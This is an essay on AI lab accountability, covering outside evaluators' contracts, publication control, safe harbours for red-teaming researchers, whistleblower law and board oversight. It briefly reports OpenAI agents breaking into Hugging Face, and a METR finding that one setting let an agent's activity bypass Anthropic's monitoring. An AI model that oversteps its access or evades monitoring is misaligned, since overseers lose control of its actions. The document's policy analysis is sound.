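Research on other industries gives better grounds for concern. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), found that companies making food, drugs and medical devices had more product-safety problems when their chief executives received more of their pay in stock options. The link was weaker for founders, which is mildly reassuring about founder-led labs. But the options may not be the cause, since companies that want bold leaders may both pay in options and take more risks. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen partly addressed this problem in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) by using vesting dates that companies had set years in advance. When more of a chief executive's equity was about to vest, the company tended to slow its spending on research and equipment. Safety work is similar because it costs money now and any benefit comes later.

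Researchers could try the same method on an AI company by studying Anthropic's lock-up. The lock-up's first release dates were fixed before anyone knew what the company's models would be doing that winter. They could check whether launches cluster just before those dates and whether bad news about safety tends to come out just after them. With so few dates, researchers could detect only a very large effect.

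## Contracts with outside evaluators and terms of service for researchers

Outside evaluators can't examine an AI company's internal systems unless the company lets them in. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. They held that position until at least 5 October, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed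 to have moved on.

This kind of conflict can arise even when nobody means to break a promise. Large companies usually have a standard contract for suppliers, and a typical clause, invented here as an example, might read: "The Company owns all results of the Services, and Supplier will not disclose them without the Company's written consent." That is reasonable when the supplier is designing a website, since the client has paid for the design. In a safety evaluation, the same clause would give the company ownership of any evidence against its own product.

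### Confidentiality and control over publication

Some secrecy is necessary because an evaluator may see training methods that competitors would want, or learn how to make a model explain something dangerous. Evaluators also need secrecy to protect their unpublished test questions, which lose their value if a developer can prepare a model for them (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

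The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

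METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible given the subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers could not weigh the evidence for themselves, as they would want to with a range that wide.

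METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

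Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators' staff can say in conversation. METR (2026) tells its employees not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and lists "confirming we don't have access to something" among the slips to avoid. The rules are sensible for an organisation that several competitors trust with secrets. But if a company made a misleading public claim, a METR researcher who knew this from confidential information could not casually correct it, so an evaluator's silence does not imply agreement.

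Companies also ask to see reports before publication, which lets them correct mistakes and catch accidental leaks. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the cuts on LessWrong, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That defence is fair for this report, but it would not justify the same terms for a formal audit.

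If a company can block a report altogether, the public record becomes biased even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 40 of which find a serious problem, and companies block half of those 40. The public then sees 80 reviews, and

20 ÷ 80 = 25%

of them report a serious problem, when the true rate is 40%. This isn't purely hypothetical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto negative results.

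Anthropic's terms with METR appear better than that. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the company can require redactions. These reports can both be right, since Anthropic could remove evidence from the analysis without being able to stop its publication.

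Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. New firms probably do make more mistakes, but they also have less reputation to protect them in a dispute and may badly need the work, so they are the least able to resist an unreasonable edit. OpenAI said it was not asking for approval over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details but lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large.

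An evaluator can also show readers how a report changed. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected the company to revise the report afterwards. METR published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and recommended the original. Publishing both versions takes almost no effort and makes it much harder to soften a report without readers noticing.

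### Access, payment and termination

Companies limit what evaluators can examine, and for how long, because staff have to supervise the visit and because testing a live system can disrupt other work. But an evaluator with little time is likely to miss things. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes METR's first on-site assessment, in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely.

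At OpenAI that summer, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, investigated how the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI agreed to further visits, which brought the total to six days, but the evaluators still couldn't query the model involved. Suppose an evaluator has a 3% chance of finding a particular serious flaw on each working day. In six days she has a

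1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

chance of finding it, and in eleven weeks, or 55 working days, about 81%. A clean report after six days would therefore be weak evidence of safety, so evaluators ought to state how long they had and what they couldn't reach.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, has proposed a way to reduce the conflict over access to training. Charnock and colleagues report that a developer could start by running an evaluator's tests on its own partly trained models, and allow more direct inspection later. This would keep the developer's training methods private at first, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

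A company can also refuse access altogether. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Even government institutes often need a company's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In the United States, companies agreed in August to a voluntary framework for government review of their models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. So outsiders can't check whether government reviewers are free to report what they find.

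Evaluations are expensive, and a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client that pays it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access and *tokens*, the units in which companies charge for use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture as an example of a developer paying for its own evaluation. Accenture is too large to need the fee, but it also sells services built on Anthropic's models.

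A company needs to be able to end access quickly if an evaluator leaks secrets or ignores security rules. But if it can end access for any reason, the evaluator has to consider whether an unwelcome report will cost it future work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". METR has nevertheless published its disagreements with Anthropic. It is well known, so dropping it would attract attention, but a company could drop a small firm without anyone noticing.

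According to Reuters, the parties have also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks between competitors, but it would make evaluators more dependent on the company that gave them access.

### Proposed minimum terms

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a sign of growing agreement on what evaluators need, and also cite it for complaints about "razor-thin" deadlines. The forum has since endorsed on-site assessments and outlined minimum conditions for them.

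Charnock and colleagues propose more detailed terms. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal. They would work at the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company would have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and could not use that right to hide bad news. Evaluators would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions.

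METR's terms at Anthropic met that last condition. But a right to remove *any* non-public information is broad, because almost everything an evaluator learns on site is non-public. A better clause would list the protected categories, such as training methods and instructions for causing harm, and require the company to name a category for each redaction.

Someone would still have to settle disputes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest an independent authority to decide what access an evaluation needs, and a separate fund to assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. A similar proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pool money in a common fund. Such a fund would make an evaluator's next contract less dependent on a favourable report, provided the companies didn't control the fund's administrator.

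If the standard contract for outside evaluators had fair terms, a new evaluator would get them without negotiating, and a company's lawyers would have to justify any departure from them.

### A safe harbour for independent researchers

Many researchers have no separate contract with the company whose model they test and use an ordinary account under its standard terms of service. These terms usually forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, because a company can't easily tell a safety researcher from someone who wants to build a weapon. But trying to bypass the safeguards is often the only way to find out whether they work. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage this research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

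*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments for major AI developers. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith safety research from legal action, and a *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a developer that promises not to sue could still cut off their access to the model.

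A malicious user could also claim protection by saying they are doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, and that companies offer a fair appeal to anyone whose account they suspend. Vouching would help academics more than talented amateurs without an institution. A company could also limit protection to people who report flaws privately first and leave dangerous details out of anything they publish.

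OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing protection for security researchers to some academic research on model safety. It invites "responsible vulnerability research and disclosure" from hackers acting in good faith, and refers them to its bug bounty programme for detailed rules. A stolen password clearly counts as a vulnerability, but a chatbot's dangerous advice may not, so a researcher has to check those rules before she starts. Researchers who are invited to test a model may also lack permission to publish what they find. In 2025 OpenAI offered a reward for defeating ChatGPT's safeguards against biological misuse, but a non-disclosure agreement covered participants' findings.

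In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws. Four years earlier, the US Justice Department had decided to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research, but companies could still sue researchers or close their accounts. HackerOne's framework helps researchers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

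### One flaw under three documents

A hypothetical researcher at a small evaluation firm tests a model before its launch and finds a way of phrasing requests that gets detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The company thanks her, then launches the model without fixing the flaw. In its safety policy, the company promises to "support the independent publication of safety findings", but under her firm's contract she needs written consent to disclose any result. The company's terms of service also forbid users to bypass safeguards, with an exception for good-faith researchers who report a flaw privately and wait 90 days before publishing.

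The policy seems to support her, but it isn't in the contract. The contract probably also has a standard clause making it the entire agreement between the parties, which would make it hard for her to rely on a promise published elsewhere.

The researcher could open a personal account after the launch, reproduce the flaw and wait 90 days. The exception might protect her account, but the company could still argue that she knew where to look only because of her confidential work. A graduate student who found the same flaw independently could publish on day 91, while the researcher would still need the company's permission, even though she found it first and probably understands it better.

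The company could resolve the conflict by adding a clause to the contract: "Supplier may publish any safety finding 90 days after reporting it, without details that would materially help someone cause harm. This clause overrides every other term." The two sides might still disagree about which details to leave out, so the contract should also name an independent expert to decide by a set deadline.

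## Regulators and laws that police contract wording

A company can voluntarily include an override like that in its contracts, but for one kind of disclosure, US law has effectively required one since August 2011. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the regulator's staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that individual.

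### How wording alone can break the rule

The SEC first used the rule against contract wording in April 2015. When KBR, a Houston engineering company, looked into complaints of misconduct, its investigators had witnesses sign a standard confidentiality statement before the interview. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), witnesses agreed not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and accepted that they could lose their jobs for breaking this agreement. The form predated the rule, and although KBR's policy did not require investigators to use it, their manual included it as an enclosure.

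The SEC knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. It still found a violation, because a witness who obeyed the form would have needed permission from the company's lawyers to report the company. KBR paid $130,000 and added a statement that witnesses could report possible violations to any federal agency without asking or telling anyone. It also agreed to try to contact everyone in the United States who had signed the form since August 2011.

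A clause can break the rule even if it explicitly allows reports. Monolith Resources, a privately held clean-technology company in Nebraska, let departing employees take part in government investigations but made them waive any money they might receive as a result. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, and that money matters to someone who may never work in her industry again. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith $225,000 (SEC, 2023), and the company told former employees that they could accept such awards. Only 22 agreements contained the waiver. The law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023) reports that number, but mainly warns that the rule applies to private companies too. Until recently, those included all the leading independent AI labs.

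The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw used terms closer to OpenAI's. Its employment agreement banned staff from disclosing anything that could harm the firm, except where a law or an official order required it. An employee could therefore answer a subpoena but could not volunteer information. To receive deferred pay, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to sign a release stating that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Some agreements required anyone who did not sign to repay money already received, plus the firm's legal costs of recovering it. Someone who had already gone to the SEC in confidence could lie, give up the money, or arouse suspicion by asking for different wording.

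D. E. Shaw tried to fix the problem in 2017 by emailing all staff that no agreement stopped them from going to regulators, and it put the same assurance in its policies. But it did not change the employment agreement until 2019 or the release until 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC imposed a $10 million penalty in *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023). That was more than twenty times the previous record penalty under this rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*. The firm wrote to former staff who had signed the old terms after the 2017 email. The case is a warning to companies that, like Google in London, prefer a general assurance to amending their contracts. An employee may have forgotten a six-year-old email by the time she has to sign a release that contradicts it.

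The rule protects customers as well as staff. J.P. Morgan Securities asked clients who received more than $1,000 in a credit or settlement to keep everything about the account confidential. They could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it first. The SEC (2024) fined the firm $18 million, and the firm changed the form and wrote to clients who had received it. Because the rule covers any "individual", an AI company's contracts with outside evaluators could also break it if they require consent for every disclosure, with no exception for regulators.

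The property company CBRE made the largest correction to its contracts. Its separation agreement, like D. E. Shaw's, made people declare that they had filed no complaints. CBRE had added an exception in 2015, but it covered only future reports and left the declaration about past complaints in place. According to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*, once CBRE learned of the investigation, it audited similar agreements in 54 countries, changed more than 300 agreements and policy templates, and notified 884 people who had signed in the previous two years.

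The fines bear little relation to the number of people who signed:

| Company | Year | Penalty | Known signers | Penalty per signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | $130,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | $225,000 | 22 | About $10,200 |
| CBRE | 2023 | $375,000 | 884 | About $420 |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | $10 million | About 400 (release only) | About $25,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | $18 million | At least 362 | At most $49,700 |
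| Foot Locker | 2026 | $148,000 | About 148 | About $1,000 |

The SEC directly supervises D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan Securities as registered financial firms, which probably explains much of the difference between their fines and Monolith's. An AI company would more likely face a fine like Monolith's, which would have little effect on it.

### Whether the rule changes what companies do

Companies can fairly object that the SEC punishes them for wording that may have harmed nobody. In the KBR, Monolith, CBRE and Foot Locker cases, the SEC knew of no employee whom the wording had silenced. In the D. E. Shaw case, it knew of one former employee whom the agreements had "initially discouraged". But the SEC is badly placed to find such people, because those who stayed silent would not have told it why. It presumably heard about the former D. E. Shaw employee because he or she eventually came forward.

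Every company accused under the SEC rule has settled, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so no court has decided whether such clauses impede anyone. An AI company with a large legal budget might be the first to contest an accusation in court.

Other companies have been slow to change their practices in response to the rule. After the KBR case, the SEC (2015) urged employers to review their "existing and historical agreements". Monolith started using its award waiver five years later. Foot Locker had one from at least July 2020 and began removing it in March 2024, before the SEC contacted the company. But it used several templates and missed some, so the waiver remained in a few agreements until June, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026).

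Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that the SEC will fine it $225,000. Its expected fine is

0.01 × $225,000 = $2,250,

which is less than the $5,000 redraft in the earlier example. A company that cared only about the fine would leave the clause alone. Legal fees and bad publicity may tip the balance, but only if the company believes the SEC is looking.

That belief has probably weakened. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller counted 67 SEC enforcement actions of all kinds in the six months to March 2026, against 201 a year earlier (*SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, 2026). The SEC (2026) later reported 235 standalone actions for the full year to September, so the pace seems to have recovered in the second half. The Foot Locker settlement in May was the first over this kind of wording since January 2025, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot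 Locker* (2026).

### The complaint against OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, about a complaint they had filed. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged faults in OpenAI's agreements:

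- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

If the allegations are accurate, the SEC had strong precedents. It had already charged KBR for requiring consent, J.P. Morgan Securities for demanding secrecy about its own agreement, and Monolith for taking away whistleblower awards. OpenAI might have pointed to exceptions elsewhere in its documents, but the SEC had charged CBRE despite such an exception. The complaint and the contracts attached to it are confidential, so outsiders can't compare the clauses in detail.

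The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it notify all current and former staff. The inspection could have covered people whom OpenAI's voluntary release letters in May had missed.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long supported whistleblowers, obtained the letter. His staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, asking for copies of any revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. Even one request would have suggested that staff believed they needed permission, but zero would have been harder to interpret, because frightened employees might not ask.

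An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. She also said the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The word "all" was wrong, because Jason Kwon told another group of senators that same week that OpenAI would not enforce the provisions except where they were mutual, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reports. Dropping non-disparagement clauses would also leave any consent requirement or award waiver in place. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had updated its documents, but Grassley's office said the company had not yet handed over the documents the office had requested.

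The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over these agreements. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have closed one, never opened one, or still have one open. The SEC normally has five years to seek a fine, which would give it until the spring of 2029 for agreements signed in the spring of 2024. OpenAI's corrections would not protect it from a fine. Foot Locker paid one in 2026 over a clause it had abandoned two years earlier.

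Even a successful case would usually win only an exception for reports to government agencies. A researcher could then tell the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors about a failed safety test, but the exception would not cover telling a newspaper or publishing an essay arguing that the test was too easy.

### Making employers search for void clauses

California has tried a method that doesn't depend on complaints. Employers there had kept using non-competes that the state's courts would not enforce, so in 2023 the legislature passed AB 1076, which made it unlawful to put a void non-compete in an employment contract. Employers also had to look for existing ones and, by 14 February 2024, tell each affected employee that the clause was void, along with affected former employees who had worked for them after 1 January 2022. Each person had to get an individual written notice at their last known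 postal and email addresses.

This is a document audit required by law. To comply, a company has to collect its templates and signed agreements, pick out the void clauses, and match them to people who may have left two years earlier. A failure counts as unfair competition, for which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each missing notice as a separate violation, a company that ignored 400 people could owe

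400 × $2,500 = $1 million.

There is little evidence of how many employers complied. They did not have to send the state copies of the notices or report how many they had issued, so California has no official count. A worker who received nothing can't tell whether her employer found no void clause or never looked. The SEC handled this better by requiring KBR to certify its repairs in writing and supply evidence. California could likewise require employers to certify how many templates they checked and how many people they notified.

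A search for one kind of clause can also miss other problems. AB 1076's deadline fell three months before the public learned of OpenAI's exit papers. A lawyer checking those papers for non-competes could have read the threat to vested equity without flagging it, because AB 1076 didn't cover such threats. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI made such a check.

Two other laws require employers to put a warning in the contract itself. One is California's SB 331, in force since 2022, which applies to non-disparagement clauses in employment and separation agreements. The agreement must state that the signer may discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". Employers must also tell departing employees that they can consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. That may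 explain OpenAI's seven-day deadline, since seven days normally contain five business days. If so, OpenAI based its deadline on the legal minimum and did not readily give employees more time.

Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has required employers to include a different notice in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors, or to refer them to a policy that contains it. The notice must tell them that they have immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. The penalty for leaving it out is weak. The company loses the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that person over trade secrets, so an employer that never sues faces no penalty. An employee who hasn't seen the notice may not know that she can report her concerns.

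### What SB 53 protects

Most of these laws deal with unlawful conduct, but an AI company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills that gap. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents a *covered employee* from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against the employee for reporting them.

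That protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's own rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" through a *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

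She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who reported a monthly update and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. If she sues over retaliation, the company faces the same burden of proof as xAI does in Devin Kim's case.

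Suppose an engineer whose job is to make training faster learns that her company has launched a model without a bioweapons test that its published safety framework requires, and she wants to tell a newspaper. SB 53 does not protect her, because assessing catastrophic risks is not her job. Her colleague on the safety team is probably covered, but the law does not list journalists among the people he can tell.

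Older laws may help the engineer more. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so skipping the test may itself be unlawful. California's general whistleblower law would then protect her if she reported it to a manager or a government agency. Under SB 331, a non-disparagement clause could not stop her from discussing conduct she reasonably believed to be unlawful, and that law does not limit whom she tells. Her lawyer could argue that she may therefore talk to a newspaper, but that argument is untested. A court might decide that a missing model test is not an unlawful act "in the workplace", since SB 331 amended laws about harassment and discrimination. SB 331 also restricts only what the company can make her sign, so it would help her much less if the company fired her for the interview.

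If the framework never required the test and the engineer simply thinks the launch is reckless, she can't point to an unlawful act, so none of these laws clearly protects her. Her colleague could still report the danger to the attorney general if it was specific and severe enough. SB 53 therefore protects only a small group of staff who report the lawful dangers behind the 2024 open letter, and only if they report them to officials or inside the company.

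OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 could become a test of SB 53's protections. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, reports that the company accused them of sharing confidential material. People in such jobs may well be covered employees. SB 53 would then protect them for telling the attorney general or a manager about a catastrophic danger, but not for sending the same material to a friend at another lab. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but exempts those reports from public-records requests, so Nolan is largely right about what the public learns.

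### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes safety and reporting duties much like California's but has no whistleblower section. There is less need for one because New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law has been broken. The engineer who trains models would therefore be better off in New York than in California if she went to a manager or a public body, but she would still have no right to tell the press.

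The European Union comes closest to protecting AI lab staff who disclose safety concerns. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects staff, former staff, contractors and job applicants, whatever their role. They can go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has acted in time. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that a regulator would probably ignore them or expose them to retaliation. No contract can waive these rights, and a person who had good reason to think a disclosure was necessary is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause. The disclosure must still concern a breach of the AI Act or conduct that defeats its purpose. An American company's employee in Dublin can use the directive, but a colleague fired in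 San Francisco probably can't.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it has not passed. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry, and protect reports of lawbreaking and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment agreement could waive their rights. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to managers and the government but not to the press.

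After OpenAI's dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to protect the company's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Members of Congress have also proposed three larger measures to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), so SB 53's protections should survive if one passes. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The public would depend less on employees' willingness to risk their jobs, though the evaluators would still need staff to talk to them candidly.

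### The trade-secret objection

AI companies have a serious argument against broad disclosure rights. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, so she can be mistaken and still disclose a training method worth billions of dollars. A state attorney general's office may also be easier to hack than a leading lab, and foreign governments would like to read what it receives.

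But employers already bear most of this risk. Since 2016, federal law has let people who suspect lawbreaking give trade secrets to officials in confidence. D. E. Shaw's business also depends on secrets, and its exit letters reminded staff who had worked on quantitative trading strategies to keep them. The firm still had to let those people take documents to regulators without telling it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. A useful report also seldom has to include the most valuable secrets. To show that a company skipped a test, the attorney general needs the launch date, the framework and perhaps an internal message, but not the model's weights.

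The objection is much stronger against disclosure to journalists, who have no duty to protect a company's secrets and may not recognise a dangerous technical detail. The EU's conditions are a reasonable compromise, because people must normally go to a regulator first but can go public if that fails or the danger can't wait.

Protecting trade secrets can't justify the other clauses that the SEC has punished. A company doesn't protect any secret by making a departing employee give up a whistleblower award or declare that she has never complained to the government. Forbidding her to criticise a product using publicly available facts doesn't protect one either.

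## Which internal checks find the conflict

A company doesn't need a regulator to find a clause that conflicts with its stated values, because it already has the documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had executives, lawyers and directors who could have read theirs. The known results are poor:

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive signature | Four executives signed parts of the papers and kept the terms | Signers unknown | Signers unknown |
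| Review by counsel or HR | Staff noticed one provision about a month before the press did, but announced nothing | Someone edited one agreement and left the template alone | Google changed the template for new hires and left old contracts alone |
| Board review | None known before the scandal | None known before OpenAI's scandal | None known |
| Document audit | None known before the scandal | Began two weeks after the OpenAI story | None known |
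| Employee objection | One objector received a new threat | One employee won exceptions, and later a full release | Staff won an assurance but no amendment |
| Publication | OpenAI dropped most of the terms within five days | Anthropic admitted the practice within days | The first reports mentioned no change to old contracts |

Secrecy may explain some of the gaps. A board that quietly questioned a template would have had little reason to announce it.

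### Executives and lawyers

An executive who signs a document may not see the other documents that give it force. At OpenAI, the non-disparagement clause and the terms that threatened employees' equity were in separate documents. Executives also have a reason not to look closely, because the people bound by these clauses are often best placed to criticise the executives.

A signature would be a better check if the signer also had to certify a specific sentence, such as "This agreement does not stop anyone from publicly criticising our safety work." An executive could still sign that without thinking, but she could hardly say later that nobody had raised the issue.

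Lawyers read more closely, but usually to check that a clause is lawful and protects the client. A lawyer who deletes a non-disparagement clause may be blamed when a former employee attacks the company, but will get no credit for a useful safety warning that the deletion made possible. If the lawyer's own firm supplied the template, objecting to it would also mean criticising colleagues' work. The company can partly fix this by giving the lawyer its published commitments and asking for a written opinion on whether the template conflicts with them.

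### What reaches the board

Directors meet a few times a year and mostly read what managers send them. They normally see budgets, large deals, serious lawsuits, executive pay and equity plans. Suppose a board reviews every contract worth more than $10 million. A $100,000 severance agreement will never reach it, even if the company uses the same form 400 times and spends

400 × $100,000 = $40 million.

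Equity documents are more likely to reach the board, but they can mislead when read alone. A director who read only the founding documents of OpenAI's holding company would not have seen the lifelong ban on criticism without asking for the release agreement.

Special safety bodies don't clearly fill this gap. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee "provides governance over safety and security practices" throughout the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and require reports from management. Fortune (2025) reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information the board receives. But a condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) keeps him and at least one other nonprofit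 director off the company's board in the long run.

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees who elect the company's directors can also remove them. The board approves the Responsible Scaling Policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards.

None of these powers expressly covers employment documents. OpenAI's committee could probably get the exit papers by asking for them, while Anthropic's trustees would have to rely mainly on the directors they choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on having a board-level risk committee. OpenAI received 90%, Anthropic 25%, and nine others 10% or less. Those scores concern oversight of models, so they are little evidence that OpenAI's committee has reviewed its severance agreements.

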